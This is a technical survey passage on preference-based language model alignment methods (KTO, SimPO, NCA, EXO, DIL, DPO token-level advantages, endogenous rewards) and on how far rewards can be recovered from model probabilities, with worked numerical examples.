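KTO, a method by Ethayarajh and colleagues, learns from single responses that someone has marked as wanted or unwanted. With no second response to the same prompt, nothing cancels the prompt's constant, so KTO compares each implicit reward with a baseline, z = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). By the definition of the KL divergence, z is the average implicit reward of the model's own output. The losses are

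wanted: −λ_w · σ( r̂(x, y) − z)

unwanted: −λ_l · σ( z − r̂(x, y) )

where λ_w and λ_l are weights for the two kinds of example. A high score here means "better than what the model usually produces". For the ideal policy at β = 1, z is 0.30, so C is above the baseline and B, at 0.23, is just below it. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so a response marked as wanted that scores far below the baseline hardly moves the weights. DPO gives its largest steps to pairs that it ranks badly. KTO is therefore less exposed to wrong labels, but it also learns less from hard examples.

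Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model. Their reward is a scaled average of the log-probability per token, where |y| is the number of tokens:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y | x)

The loss is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ ), where γ is the margin by which the reward of the preferred response y_w should exceed that of the rejected response y_l. The reward r divides a response's log-probability by its length |y|, because otherwise long responses would score lower for having more tokens. The loss has no KL penalty, so β only sets the scale of the reward, and values of 2 to 2.5 worked well.

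Meng and colleagues made this change because users receive text drawn from π alone. A response can have a high implicit reward under DPO and still be improbable, as C is compared with B. In their experiments, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of DPO's training pairs. If A, B and C were single tokens, and SimPO fitted the true gaps at β = 1 without a margin, the policy would give them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The energy no longer includes the reference term. The drawback is that SimPO's reward measures how readily the model produces a text, which partly reflects tendencies from pretraining that no labeler judged.

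SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares chatbot answers. But this advantage depends on the setting. When Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on other data and used a newer judge, DPO won 16.4% of comparisons and SimPO 15.3%.

### Fitting the energy-based target directly

If responses come with numerical rewards, a developer can aim for π* without first turning those numbers into comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from a guessing task. Someone draws a response either from π* or from π_ref, with equal chances, and the model has to guess which. The probability that it came from π* is

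π*(y | x) / ( π*(y | x) + π_ref(y | x) ) = σ( r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) )

For A, B and C at β = 1, this is 32%, 56% and 77%. Their method, NCA, uses the policy's log-ratio h = log(π/π_ref) to make the guess. For K responses with rewards r₁ to r_K, the loss is

−Σ [ q_i · log σ(h_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−h_i) ], with q_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ exp(r_j/β)

The first part pushes a response's log-ratio up and the second pushes it down. At the start of training, responses whose share q_i is above 1/K rise and the others fall. (The original has a further factor on the log-ratios, which is set to 1 here.)

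Because each guess concerns a single response, NCA trains each response's log-ratio, including the constant −log Z, while DPO trains only the difference between two responses' log-ratios. Under DPO, both responses can therefore become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster, and researchers often observe this. Chen and colleagues found that NCA kept the preferred response from losing probability and outperformed DPO on mathematics and coding. Their second method, InfoNCA, compares all K responses at once. It computes the shares p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ exp(h_j) and minimises −Σ q_i · log p_i. With two responses and all of q on the preferred one, this is the DPO loss at β = 1.

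EXO uses the same two sets of shares but measures the divergence in the other direction. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, minimise

Σ p_i · log( p_i / q_i )

"Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment" proves that, with enough samples from the reference model, each EXO step goes in the same direction as a step on the RLHF objective, whatever the network can express. DPO's general form corresponds to the KL divergence averaged over the optimal policy π*, the direction that Khalifa and colleagues used. If the network can't represent π* exactly, EXO tends to concentrate on some of the best responses, while DPO tends to spread probability over all of them and some poor ones in between. When the data consist only of comparisons, EXO sets the target probability q to 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser,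 which makes the target log-ratio difference finite. With ε = 0.1, the log-ratios should differ by 2.2.

Ji and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. With training on comparisons alone, GPT-4 rated EXO's summaries above the labelers' preferred ones 55% of the time, and DPO's 30.5% of the time. With a reward model, the win rates were 64% for EXO, 52% for PPO and 41% for DPO.

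### Preferences as evidence about a target model

All these methods either begin with a reward or end with one. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) had already described alignment as matching a target distribution, but there the developer constructs the target. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025), assume instead that an ideal language model π° exists and that human choices reveal its probabilities:

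P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π°(y₁ | x)^c / ( π°(y₁ | x)^c + π°(y₂ | x)^c )

The positive constant c controls how strongly differences in probability affect choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model with c · log π° as the reward, and it doesn't contain the reference model. In the three-answer example with c = 1, the target is 9% A, 24% B and 67% C.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025), a later version of the same paper, argues against reward maximisation. Preference data contain no rewards, so maximising one needs justification. Existing proofs show that RLHF converges to the optimum of its own objective, which the paper calls a tautology. As data accumulate, a developer should also be able to rely more on the data and less on the penalty, by lowering β. But if β goes to zero, the policy collapses onto a single response, and if β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to the reference model however much data there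 is. In the example, no value of β makes RLHF reach the target of 9%, 24% and 67%.

The paper derives three training objectives from its assumption.

- Preference maximum likelihood minimises −log σ( c · log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) ) plus a separate KL penalty. It resembles DPO, with the reference model moved out of the comparison and into the penalty.
- Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the policy to predict the same choice probabilities as that model.
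- Reverse KL minimisation is RLHF with a bonus of c times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. As c goes to zero, it becomes ordinary RLHF.

For all three, Yun and colleagues prove that the divergence from π° shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. They set the KL penalty to zero and assume that the network can express π°, rewards are bounded, and the data cover the responses π° would give. The bound for reverse KL can be much smaller than the one for maximum likelihood, which fits the common finding that RLHF outperforms DPO.

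In tests on Reddit summaries with models the same size as Ji and colleagues', each corrected objective scored 1 to 3 points above the standard version. The scores were 49.1% against 47.3% for DPO, and 73.0% against 72.0% for RLHF. The methods with a reward model scored more than 20 points higher than those without one, so correcting the objective seems to matter less than how the method uses the comparisons.

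The central assumption is also hard to take literally. If a good answer has a thousand equally good wordings, π° must divide its probability among them, and each may end up less probable than a mediocre answer with only one wording. Under the assumption, people would then have to prefer the mediocre answer. The dilemma about β is less troubling if, like Korbak and colleagues, one views the reference model as a prior, because staying close to it is then part of the aim.

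### RLHF as imitation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, reach a similar position from the training procedure itself. They take the energy-based policy π_ref · exp(r) / Z and fit it to the preferred responses alone, as if those were demonstrations. The loss for each one is

−r(x, y_w) + log Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y))

Replacing the sum over all responses with an average over just the preferred and the rejected response gives the Bradley–Terry loss plus a constant. On this account, training a reward model means imitating the preferred responses, and the reinforcement learning step distils that model into an ordinary language model.

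The replacement is crude, and it makes a large difference in the example. If people compare pairs drawn from the reference model, 47% of the responses they choose are A, 37% are B and 16% are C. The RLHF optimum at β = 1 gives C a probability of 34%, more than twice its share of the chosen responses. RLHF therefore moves well beyond the distribution of responses that people chose, as we would expect if it extrapolates from a reward.

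Xiao and colleagues think that methods built on reward maximisation and the Bradley–Terry model tend to overfit, and that they damage reasoning by making preferred responses less likely. Their alternative, direct imitation learning (DIL), estimates the ratio of the preferred responses' distribution to the reference model's, and uses the policy itself to express it:

−π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) + ½ · ( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )²

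The implied reward is the logarithm of that ratio. The formula incorrectly treats rejected responses as samples from the reference model, but this reportedly works well in practice. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) also targets the distribution of preferred responses. It calls this distribution "true human preference", but specifies that the term refers to one annotator's data, not to preferences all humans share.

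On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 3 8B scored 46% before preference training, 39% after DPO, 32% after SimPO and 49% after DIL. With Mistral 7B, KTO scored 37% and DIL 32%, so a method can avoid the loss of reasoning without the imitation view. In summarization, DIL beat the labelers' chosen responses 60% of the time, and DPO beat them 58% of the time. With models of the same size and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO scored 30.5% on this task in Ji and colleagues' tests and 47% in Yun and colleagues', although Yun and colleagues compared against human-written references. DPO's scores differ between papers by more than most of the improvements these papers report over it, so their win rates are weak evidence about which description of the reward is right.

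## Do the scores of single tokens measure reward, value or advantage?

DPO and related methods score whole responses, but a language model's logits score single tokens. A high logit could mean that the token is good in itself, that good responses can follow it, or that it is better than the alternatives at that point. In reinforcement learning, these are the token's reward, value and advantage. Blondel and colleagues derive an exact relation between logits, rewards and values, which also shows why the rewards of single tokens can't be recovered from a policy.

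### How a logit accounts for later tokens

Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each either A or B. The reference model gives the four possible responses equal probability, and β = 1.

| Text | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 7.39 | 53% |
| AB | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |
| BA | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |
| BB | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |

The optimal policy starts with A 61% of the time. The first token receives no reward, and under the reference model the average final reward is 1 after either token. A is more likely because the policy can usually follow it with another A for a reward of 2, while after B the second token doesn't affect the reward.

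The general rule follows from the chain rule of probability. Let s be the text so far (the prompt and any tokens already written), let a be a possible next token, and let sa be s followed by a.

1. The probability of a given s is the total probability of all complete texts that begin with sa, divided by the total probability of all complete texts that begin with s.
2. For a Boltzmann distribution, each total is a sum of exp(reward) terms divided by Z, and Z cancels. For the first token A, this gives (e² + 1)/(e² + 1 + 2e) = 0.61.
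3. Write the reward of a complete text as a sum of token rewards r(s, a). This is always possible, because the last token can carry the whole reward. All completions of s share the rewards already earned in s, so these cancel too.
4. Define the *soft value* V(s) as the logarithm of the sum, over all completions of s, of exp(reward still to come). A finished text has a soft value of 0.

Taking logarithms gives

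log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s)

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it disappears when the network turns logits into probabilities. The logit, written q here, only has to satisfy

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa), where V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, a)), summed over the vocabulary

A token's logit is therefore its immediate reward plus the soft value of what can follow. For the first token, the logits are log(e² + 1) = 2.13 for A and log(2e) = 1.69 for B, and the gap of 0.43 gives A its 61% probability.

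Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the *soft Bellman equation*, and they call q a Q-function. The ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum where this one takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. It would give A a value of 2 and B a value of 1, and the best policy would always start with A. (Blondel and colleagues set β to 1 and count log π_ref as part of the reward. With a uniform reference model, this adds the same amount to every text in the example, so the calculation above leaves it out.)

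### What the conversion costs and what it assumes

We can compute the logits from the token rewards by starting at the ends of the texts and working backwards, and we can recover the token rewards from the logits by subtraction, since r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(sa). Each set of token rewards therefore corresponds to exactly one set of logits, and vice versa (a *bijection*). Working backwards solves the Bellman equation directly because a text only grows and has a maximum length. In general reinforcement learning, where an agent can return to an earlier state, proofs that the equation has a single solution usually discount later rewards.

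Converting logits into token rewards takes far less computation than converting rewards into logits. To convert the logits for one response, a program sums over the vocabulary once per position, and it can process all the positions in parallel. For 500 tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000, that is 64 million terms. Converting rewards into logits requires the same kind of sum as Z, with about 10²⁵⁵⁴ terms in this example.

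Training avoids the second calculation. Blondel and colleagues prove that fitting an autoregressive model to example texts by maximum likelihood reaches the same minimum as fitting an energy-based model, as long as both can fit the data perfectly. At that minimum, the logits already include the soft values, without anyone having computed them separately. The researchers tested this on synthetic languages with a vocabulary and maximum length small enough to calculate Z exactly. They trained an energy-based transformer that could see the whole text and an autoregressive one that could see only earlier tokens. Both converged to the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training. After conversion, the energy-based model's scores also matched the autoregressive model's logits.

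This result bears on whether training on next-token prediction teaches a model to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that it is short-sighted and doesn't. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective itself favours looking ahead, so failures to plan must come from the difficulty of reaching its minimum. Their proof doesn't address how hard that is. An autoregressive network has to score the current token and also summarise all possible futures, using only the text so far. They leave open how much harder this is than learning to score complete texts, and whether writing out intermediate reasoning makes it easier.

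Their bound on the KL divergence (2Tε, for T tokens and logit errors of up to ε) holds in both directions, but it can be far above the actual divergence. Suppose a network in the two-token example ignores the future when choosing the first token, so it starts with A half the time. It then chooses the second token with the correct probabilities. Its first-token logits can be within 0.22 of the correct ones, which gives a bound of 0.87, but the actual divergence from π* is 0.023.

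### Why token rewards are not unique

The bijection connects token rewards with logits, but a policy is a set of probabilities, and many sets of logits produce the same probabilities. Adding a constant c(s) to all the logits at one point in the text leaves the policy unchanged. It also raises V(s) by c(s), so the recovered rewards become

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − c(sa)

with c equal to 0 for a finished text. In the example, add 5 to both logits that follow a first A. The policy behaves exactly as before, but the reward for the first A falls from 0 to −5, and the rewards for the second token rise from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5. Someone who inspected these numbers would conclude that starting with A is a bad move that the next token makes up for.

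The totals are still 2 for AA and 0 for AB, because each constant is added once and subtracted once. Only the constant for the prompt remains, and it is the same for every response to that prompt. Rewards that differ in this way are related by *potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 and proved to preserve the optimal policy.

The same limit is known in other fields. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential that depends on the state (here, the text so far). More data from the same policy can't help, because the competing rewards predict identical data. The note traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economic models of people's choices over time, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it for reinforcement learning in 2021. *Fast Rates for Inverse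 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to more general settings and shows that the reward is also undetermined wherever the optimal policy has zero probability of going.

Training on next-token probabilities doesn't constrain the constant c(s), so developers can use it for something else. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses it to define an energy function inside an ordinary autoregressive network, and reports more coherent output on two language tasks and one vision task. The constant can carry information if trained to, but the policy's behaviour doesn't determine it.

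If a task gives a reward only at the end, a developer can add shaping terms to give the model feedback along the way without changing which policy is best. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes doing this with a potential based on the predicted length of the response. It notes that the guarantee that the best policy stays the same assumes a fixed potential, so it doesn't apply directly if the potential changes while the policy is training.

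### DPO's token scores as advantages

The log-ratio in DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it is tempting to read each term as the reward of one token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the terms measure by deriving DPO again, this time token by token. With the reference model and β restored, the soft Bellman equation becomes

β · log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s)

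where V(s) = β · log Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp( (r(s, a) + V(sa))/β ).

The right-hand side is the token's *advantage*, which is its immediate reward plus the value of the text up to and including the token, minus the value of the text before it. In the example, the soft values with the reference probabilities included are 1.24 for the prompt, 1.43 after A and 1.00 after B.

| Text | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Total |
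|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| AB | 0 | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 |
| BA | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| BB | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |

The first A has a positive score although it received no reward. The second token of BA has a score of 0 although it received a reward of 1, because the alternative token would have received the same reward. Each sequence's total score is its reward minus 1.24, the prompt's soft value.

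Ordinary text scores below 0 on average. Over responses drawn from the reference model, the total log-ratio times β averages −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is −0.24 here and negative for any policy that differs from π_ref. Developers often create π_ref by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If π_ref has learned the distribution of those responses, their log-probability must also fall on average during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as one reason preferred responses often become less probable.

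Among equivalent token rewards, log-ratios are the choice that makes the soft value of every text 0. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as with whole-response rewards, this choice doesn't change the optimal policy or the Bradley–Terry predictions.

To see whether trained models behave this way, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers altered a correct summary to describe an offer of 250,000 for a management position. The log-ratios changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, even though the training data only compared whole summaries. The researchers call this an early qualitative sign, and a few examples can't show how often the scores identify the right words.

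The advantage reading also implies that a search for probable text should find text with a high penalised reward. Among partial texts of the same length, the most probable one under π* has the best combination of reward so far, reference log-probability and future value. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on 256 posts with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. With five beams, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than without search. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They interpret this as over-optimisation of a flawed reward, so a stronger search can exploit errors in DPO's implicit reward much as reinforcement learning exploits those in an explicit reward model.

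Knox and colleagues had raised the related problem that researchers can learn an advantage from human preferences and mistake it for a reward. Suppose that people compare the unfinished texts A and B. If they judge only the reward earned so far, they should be indifferent. If they judge where each text is heading, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with soft value as the reward, 61% will prefer A. If researchers then train a reward model on the assumption that people judged only the reward earned so far, it will assign A 0.43 points more earned reward than B.

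The mistake matters most when someone combines the learned number with a separate reward. If a developer adds 0.43 for a first A to the original final rewards, the optimal policy starts with A 70% of the time, because the sum counts future rewards twice. If the developer instead replaces all the rewards with the log-ratios in the table, the optimal policy still starts with A 61% of the time. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) states more generally that, in settings like text generation where each action has only one possible outcome, the optimal policy's advantage function can serve as a reward that leads to the same policy. Developers can therefore get the right policy even if they misread the scores, but anyone who uses the scores to find out which words people liked will get the wrong answer for the first A.

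### Using log-ratios to check reasoning steps

A verifiable reward for the final answer doesn't show where a long mathematical solution went wrong. A *process reward model* scores every step, but training one usually requires labels for the steps, which take a lot of work to collect. The *implicit process reward model* of Yuan and colleagues needs only labels for the final answers. Its network is trained so that the logistic function of β times a solution's total log-ratio predicts whether the answer is correct, and the log-ratio of each token or step then serves as its score. PRIME, by Cui and colleagues, keeps updating such a model during reinforcement learning. This is practical because final answers are easy to check, but the updates make the scores change along with the policy, so the shaping guarantee doesn't directly cover them.

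If all the reward comes from the final answer, the ideal log-ratios up to state s add up to V(s) − V(x), where x is the prompt. The running total should then show how promising a partial solution is. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training does too little to ensure this. People using the model want scores for unfinished solutions, but the loss depends only on the total for a finished one, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the training data equally well.

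This is compatible with the bijection. If we know the probabilities of all complete texts, the chain rule fixes every token's probability and so its log-ratio, but a finite dataset contains only a few of the texts. Suppose the data determine only the totals for AA and BB, at 0.76 and −0.24. The policy in the table fits these totals, but so does one that starts with A 80% of the time, follows A with another A 67% of the time, and follows B with another B 98% of the time. Under this second policy, the first B scores −0.92 instead of −0.24, and the second B scores 0.68 instead of 0. With real text, formatting or other features that happen to accompany correct answers can determine which of these solutions a network learns.

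Gao and colleagues' repair is to train the running total directly. They divide it by the number of tokens so far:

v̄_t = (β/t) · Σ log( π(y_i | x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i) ), summed over the first t tokens

where y_<i stands for the tokens before y_i. At every point in a solution, they then train this average to predict whether the final answer will be correct. The loss at each point is −log σ(v̄_t − m) for a solution that ends correctly and −log(1 − σ(v̄_t + m)) for one that doesn't, where m is a margin that separates the two groups. Every part of a solution gets the same label, including good steps in failed attempts. This works because the label records how one continuation turned out, and across many solutions, the labels reflect how often the model succeeds from similar starting points. The target is therefore a value, and it depends on which policy writes the continuation.

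With Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, the repair greatly improved error detection. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, the average F1 score was 27.8 for log-ratios from DPO, 25.4 for the original implicit process reward model and 39.1 for the new version. The gain was much smaller for choosing the best of several complete solutions, where accuracy was 25.1%, 26.3% and 28.1% respectively. This fits the diagnosis, because choosing among complete solutions requires only the totals, which the older methods already trained.

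The better scores also helped reinforcement learning. Average accuracy over eight attempts was 14.0% with DPO's log-ratios as the reward signal and 16.3% with the repaired ones. It reached 16.7% when the researchers also updated other likely tokens at each position that the model had not generated. Each score is the change in the running total before division by length, so training and use still don't match exactly. If the average v̄ stays at 0.1 from one token to the next, the undivided total rises by 0.1, and a token that left the prediction unchanged receives a positive score. Gao and colleagues accept that these differences are neither changes in the probability of success nor unbiased estimates of future reward, and treat them as a local training signal.

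### Does pretraining produce a reward?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the stronger claim that, even before anyone collects preferences, any model trained on next-token prediction contains a general-purpose reward model, which they call the *endogenous reward*. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. One version looks for a Q-function whose policy makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Next-token prediction does the same for the tokens in its training text, so the model's logits are one such Q-function. To get the reward, they subtract from each logit the soft value of the text with that token added, as in Blondel and colleagues' conversion.

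With their scaling constant set to 1, the endogenous reward of a token is

log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(sa)

When the rewards are summed over a complete response, all the values cancel except V(x), and the total is log π(y | x) + V(x). V(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the endogenous reward is higher for the more probable response. In the earlier example, where the reference probabilities were 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, it ranks A first and C last, the reverse of the ranking by the reward from human preferences.

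The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that pretraining recovers what writers were trying to achieve. Every probability distribution is optimal for some reward in this sense, including one fitted to random strings. To call that reward the writers' own, we would have to assume that they chose their words according to its optimal policy. Li and colleagues assume this of their expert, and they acknowledge that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't reveal the true reward. Instead, they prove a bound on how far the endogenous reward's predictions about pairs of responses can be from the truth. The bound is half the response length times the largest error in a token's log-probability. For 500 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two sets of predictions can differ by at most 1 on this measure.

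Their use of inverse reinforcement learning also leaves out a temporal-difference term, which could restrict the logits. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) combines the likelihood with such a term, which links the scores at one position to the value at the next. The term can favour one set of logits over another that gives the same probabilities, which the likelihood alone can't do. Without it, the token-level endogenous reward includes whatever constants c(s) the network ended up with.

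The experiments do show that log-probabilities can help judge answers. On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four explicitly trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method that prompted the same Qwen model to judge the answers scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward did best on chat, with 84.7%, and was behind the best explicit models on mathematics, code and safety. However, the Instruct model had already had alignment training, so its probabilities reflected preference data as well as pretraining.

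The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Li and colleagues gave the model instructions suited to four different fields. On academic questions, its endogenous reward picked the preferred answer 77% of the time with the academic instructions, but only 30% of the time with the entertainment instructions. A fixed set of values in the network would not change this much. A simpler explanation is that the instructions make a certain kind of answer more probable, and the score measures how well a response fits that kind.

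In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The formula for π* may explain the gain. If the reward is log π_ref and the penalty keeps the policy close to π_ref, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C go from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. Li and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which makes the power 101, so the optimal policy would almost always give π_ref's most probable answer. This helps when that answer is usually right, as it may be in school mathematics, but it also makes common errors more common. Li and colleagues warn that the method could amplify the original model's biases and falsehoods. They also show that a second round of training on the new model's own reward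 would gain nothing.

A language model must normalise its probabilities over the vocabulary at every step, but this leaves the level of the logits free. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) claims that normalisation "anchors" the potential and so makes the endogenous reward unique, which conflicts directly with the shaping result. In the two-token example, however, adding 5 to both logits after A changed the token rewards and left all the probabilities normalised. In its own proof, the paper states that the logits determine the soft value only "up to a constant", and that constant can differ at every point in the text.

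One can make the reward unique by adopting a rule, such as setting every soft value to 0 or choosing the token rewards with the smallest total size. The *LC-ERD* proof describes its reward as the one of minimal norm, but it doesn't show that the network's logits satisfy this condition. Even if they did, the rule would only select one reward from a class of equivalent ones, and couldn't show that the writers of the training text had that reward in mind.

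The method's results don't settle the question either. On the MATH benchmark, *LC-ERD* raised the score of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 46.2% to 65.2%, compared with 53.9% for the plain endogenous reward. But it samples many solutions and learns from those whose final answers pass a check, which gives it information about correctness that the pretrained logits lack. *LC-ERD* adds this check because the endogenous reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it is logically sound.

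## How much of a reward can be recovered from a model's probabilities?

The endogenous reward showed that any single language model is optimal for some reward. The same is true of any pair of models. If π₁ and π₂ can produce the same responses, then π₂ is the exact optimum of KL-regularised training that starts from π₁ with the reward

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + f(x)

where f is any function of the prompt. To check this, put the reward into the formula for π*. The product π₁ · exp(r/β) equals π₂ · exp(f(x)/β), and normalising removes the last factor. Nobody needs to have trained π₂ from π₁. The formula works for two models from different companies, which is how researchers have compared Llama with Gemma, and it works if π₂ is a copy of π₁ with random noise added to its weights. The noisy copy then has a reward function that favours its own mistakes.

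A practical case is *on-policy distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student writes the responses, and at each token the training program moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this is a form of reinforcement learning. If π_T is the teacher and π_ref is any third model, then

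KL(π ‖ π_T) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − the average of log( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from π

Minimising the left side is the same as maximising the reward log(π_T/π_ref) with β = 1. Because π_ref cancels, a single run of imitation maximises infinitely many rewards, one for each possible π_ref. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) gives the same derivation for single tokens and any reference that assigns every token a nonzero probability.

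The claim that a model has a reward is therefore trivial as a statement about two probability distributions. It holds for every pair, so it can't distinguish a carefully aligned model from a damaged one. It becomes informative when we use it to predict something outside the two models. If developers tuned π₂ from π₁ on a known reward, the log-ratio should agree with that reward on new responses. If the log-ratio captures a preference and not just a quirk of one network, it should also be useful for training a different network. Researchers have tested both predictions, though even a perfect result would leave parts of the reward undetermined.

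### What the log-ratio leaves open

Because f(x) can be anything, we can't use log-ratios to determine which of two prompts has the better responses. Suppose a poem has a log-ratio of 2 and a tax calculation has a log-ratio of −1. Tuning made the poem 7.4 times as probable as before, given its prompt, but the training reward may still have been higher for the tax calculation. Asking the model which task it would rather do doesn't help, because that question is a new prompt with its own f(x).

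The scale of the reward is also unknown. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 produce the same policy as rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that comparing two checkpoints (saved versions of a network) gives only r/β, not r or β separately. We can still compare the gaps between rewards for answers to the same prompt. In the three-answer example, the gap between C and B equals the gap between B and A, whatever the value of β.

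The choice of reference model can even change the ranking. The table below uses the same tuned model throughout, with probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%.

| Answer | Log-ratio if the reference is 60%, 30%, 10% | if it is uniform | if it is 20%, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.77 | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| C | 1.23 | 0.03 | −0.38 |

C has the highest reward against the original reference, B against a uniform one, and A against a reference that already favoured C. To recover the training reward, the right reference is the model from which training started. But a chat model has usually gone through several stages of training, and the log-ratio between the last model and the first is the sum of the log-ratios for all the stages. One of those stages may have been imitation of written answers, for which nobody specified a reward. Someone who has only the pretrained and final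 models can't separate the contributions of the stages.

The log-ratio is unreliable for responses that neither model would produce. It is undefined if both probabilities are zero. Real networks never output exactly zero, but a token whose probability rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ during tuning has a log-ratio of 4.6, the same as a token that rises from 0.9% to 90%. The rise to 90% almost certainly reflects training, but the rise to 10⁻⁶ may be an accident, because training does very little to make such small probabilities accurate.

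### The same limits in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long known about this kind of ambiguity. In 2000, Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so knowing that a behaviour is optimal isn't enough to identify the reward. They added criteria, such as preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Skalse and colleagues later worked out which rewards are consistent with each of several kinds of data, and which uses of a reward the ambiguity would affect.

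On this view, a policy trained with a KL penalty is unusually informative, because the relative sizes of the reward gaps can be recovered from it as well as the best response. The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for training the same model again from the same reference, but it does matter if the reference changes or if someone reads the recovered rewards as a description of what the model values.

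All this assumes that the model maximises its reward well. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in 2018. They treated behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, and showed that many combinations of the two explain the same behaviour. In the example, ideal KL-regularised training on rewards of 0, 1 and 2 gives the 28–38–34 split. A planner aimed at minimising reward gives the same split if the rewards are 0, −1 and −2, and a planner that ignores rewards can give it whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that choosing the simplest combination doesn't reliably identify the right one, because absurd combinations like the last two can be about as simple as the sensible one.

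The problem is less severe for language models than for people, because developers know which algorithm they ran and can rule out the absurd planners. But ordinary training errors still make a real network fall short of π*. If training moved too little probability to C, for example, C's log-ratio will be too low, and someone who sees only the probabilities can't tell whether the cause was a lower reward or incomplete training.

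### Attempts to recover a known reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They supplied the reward themselves, so they could compare it with the reward they recovered. Instead of log-ratios, they used *maximum-margin* inverse reinforcement learning. This method fits a scoring function to pairs of texts, one representing the tuned model's behaviour and the other the untuned model's, so that the first scores well above the second. Here the scoring function was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and pairs it ranked in the wrong order counted twice as heavily in the loss.

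The first test used sentences in which the 70-million-parameter model supplied only an adjective. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of 500 completions were toxic, and afterwards none were. The recovered reward had a precision of 75%, a recall of 90% and a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true reward. It separated toxic from non-toxic adjectives fairly well but reproduced the true reward's ordering only roughly.

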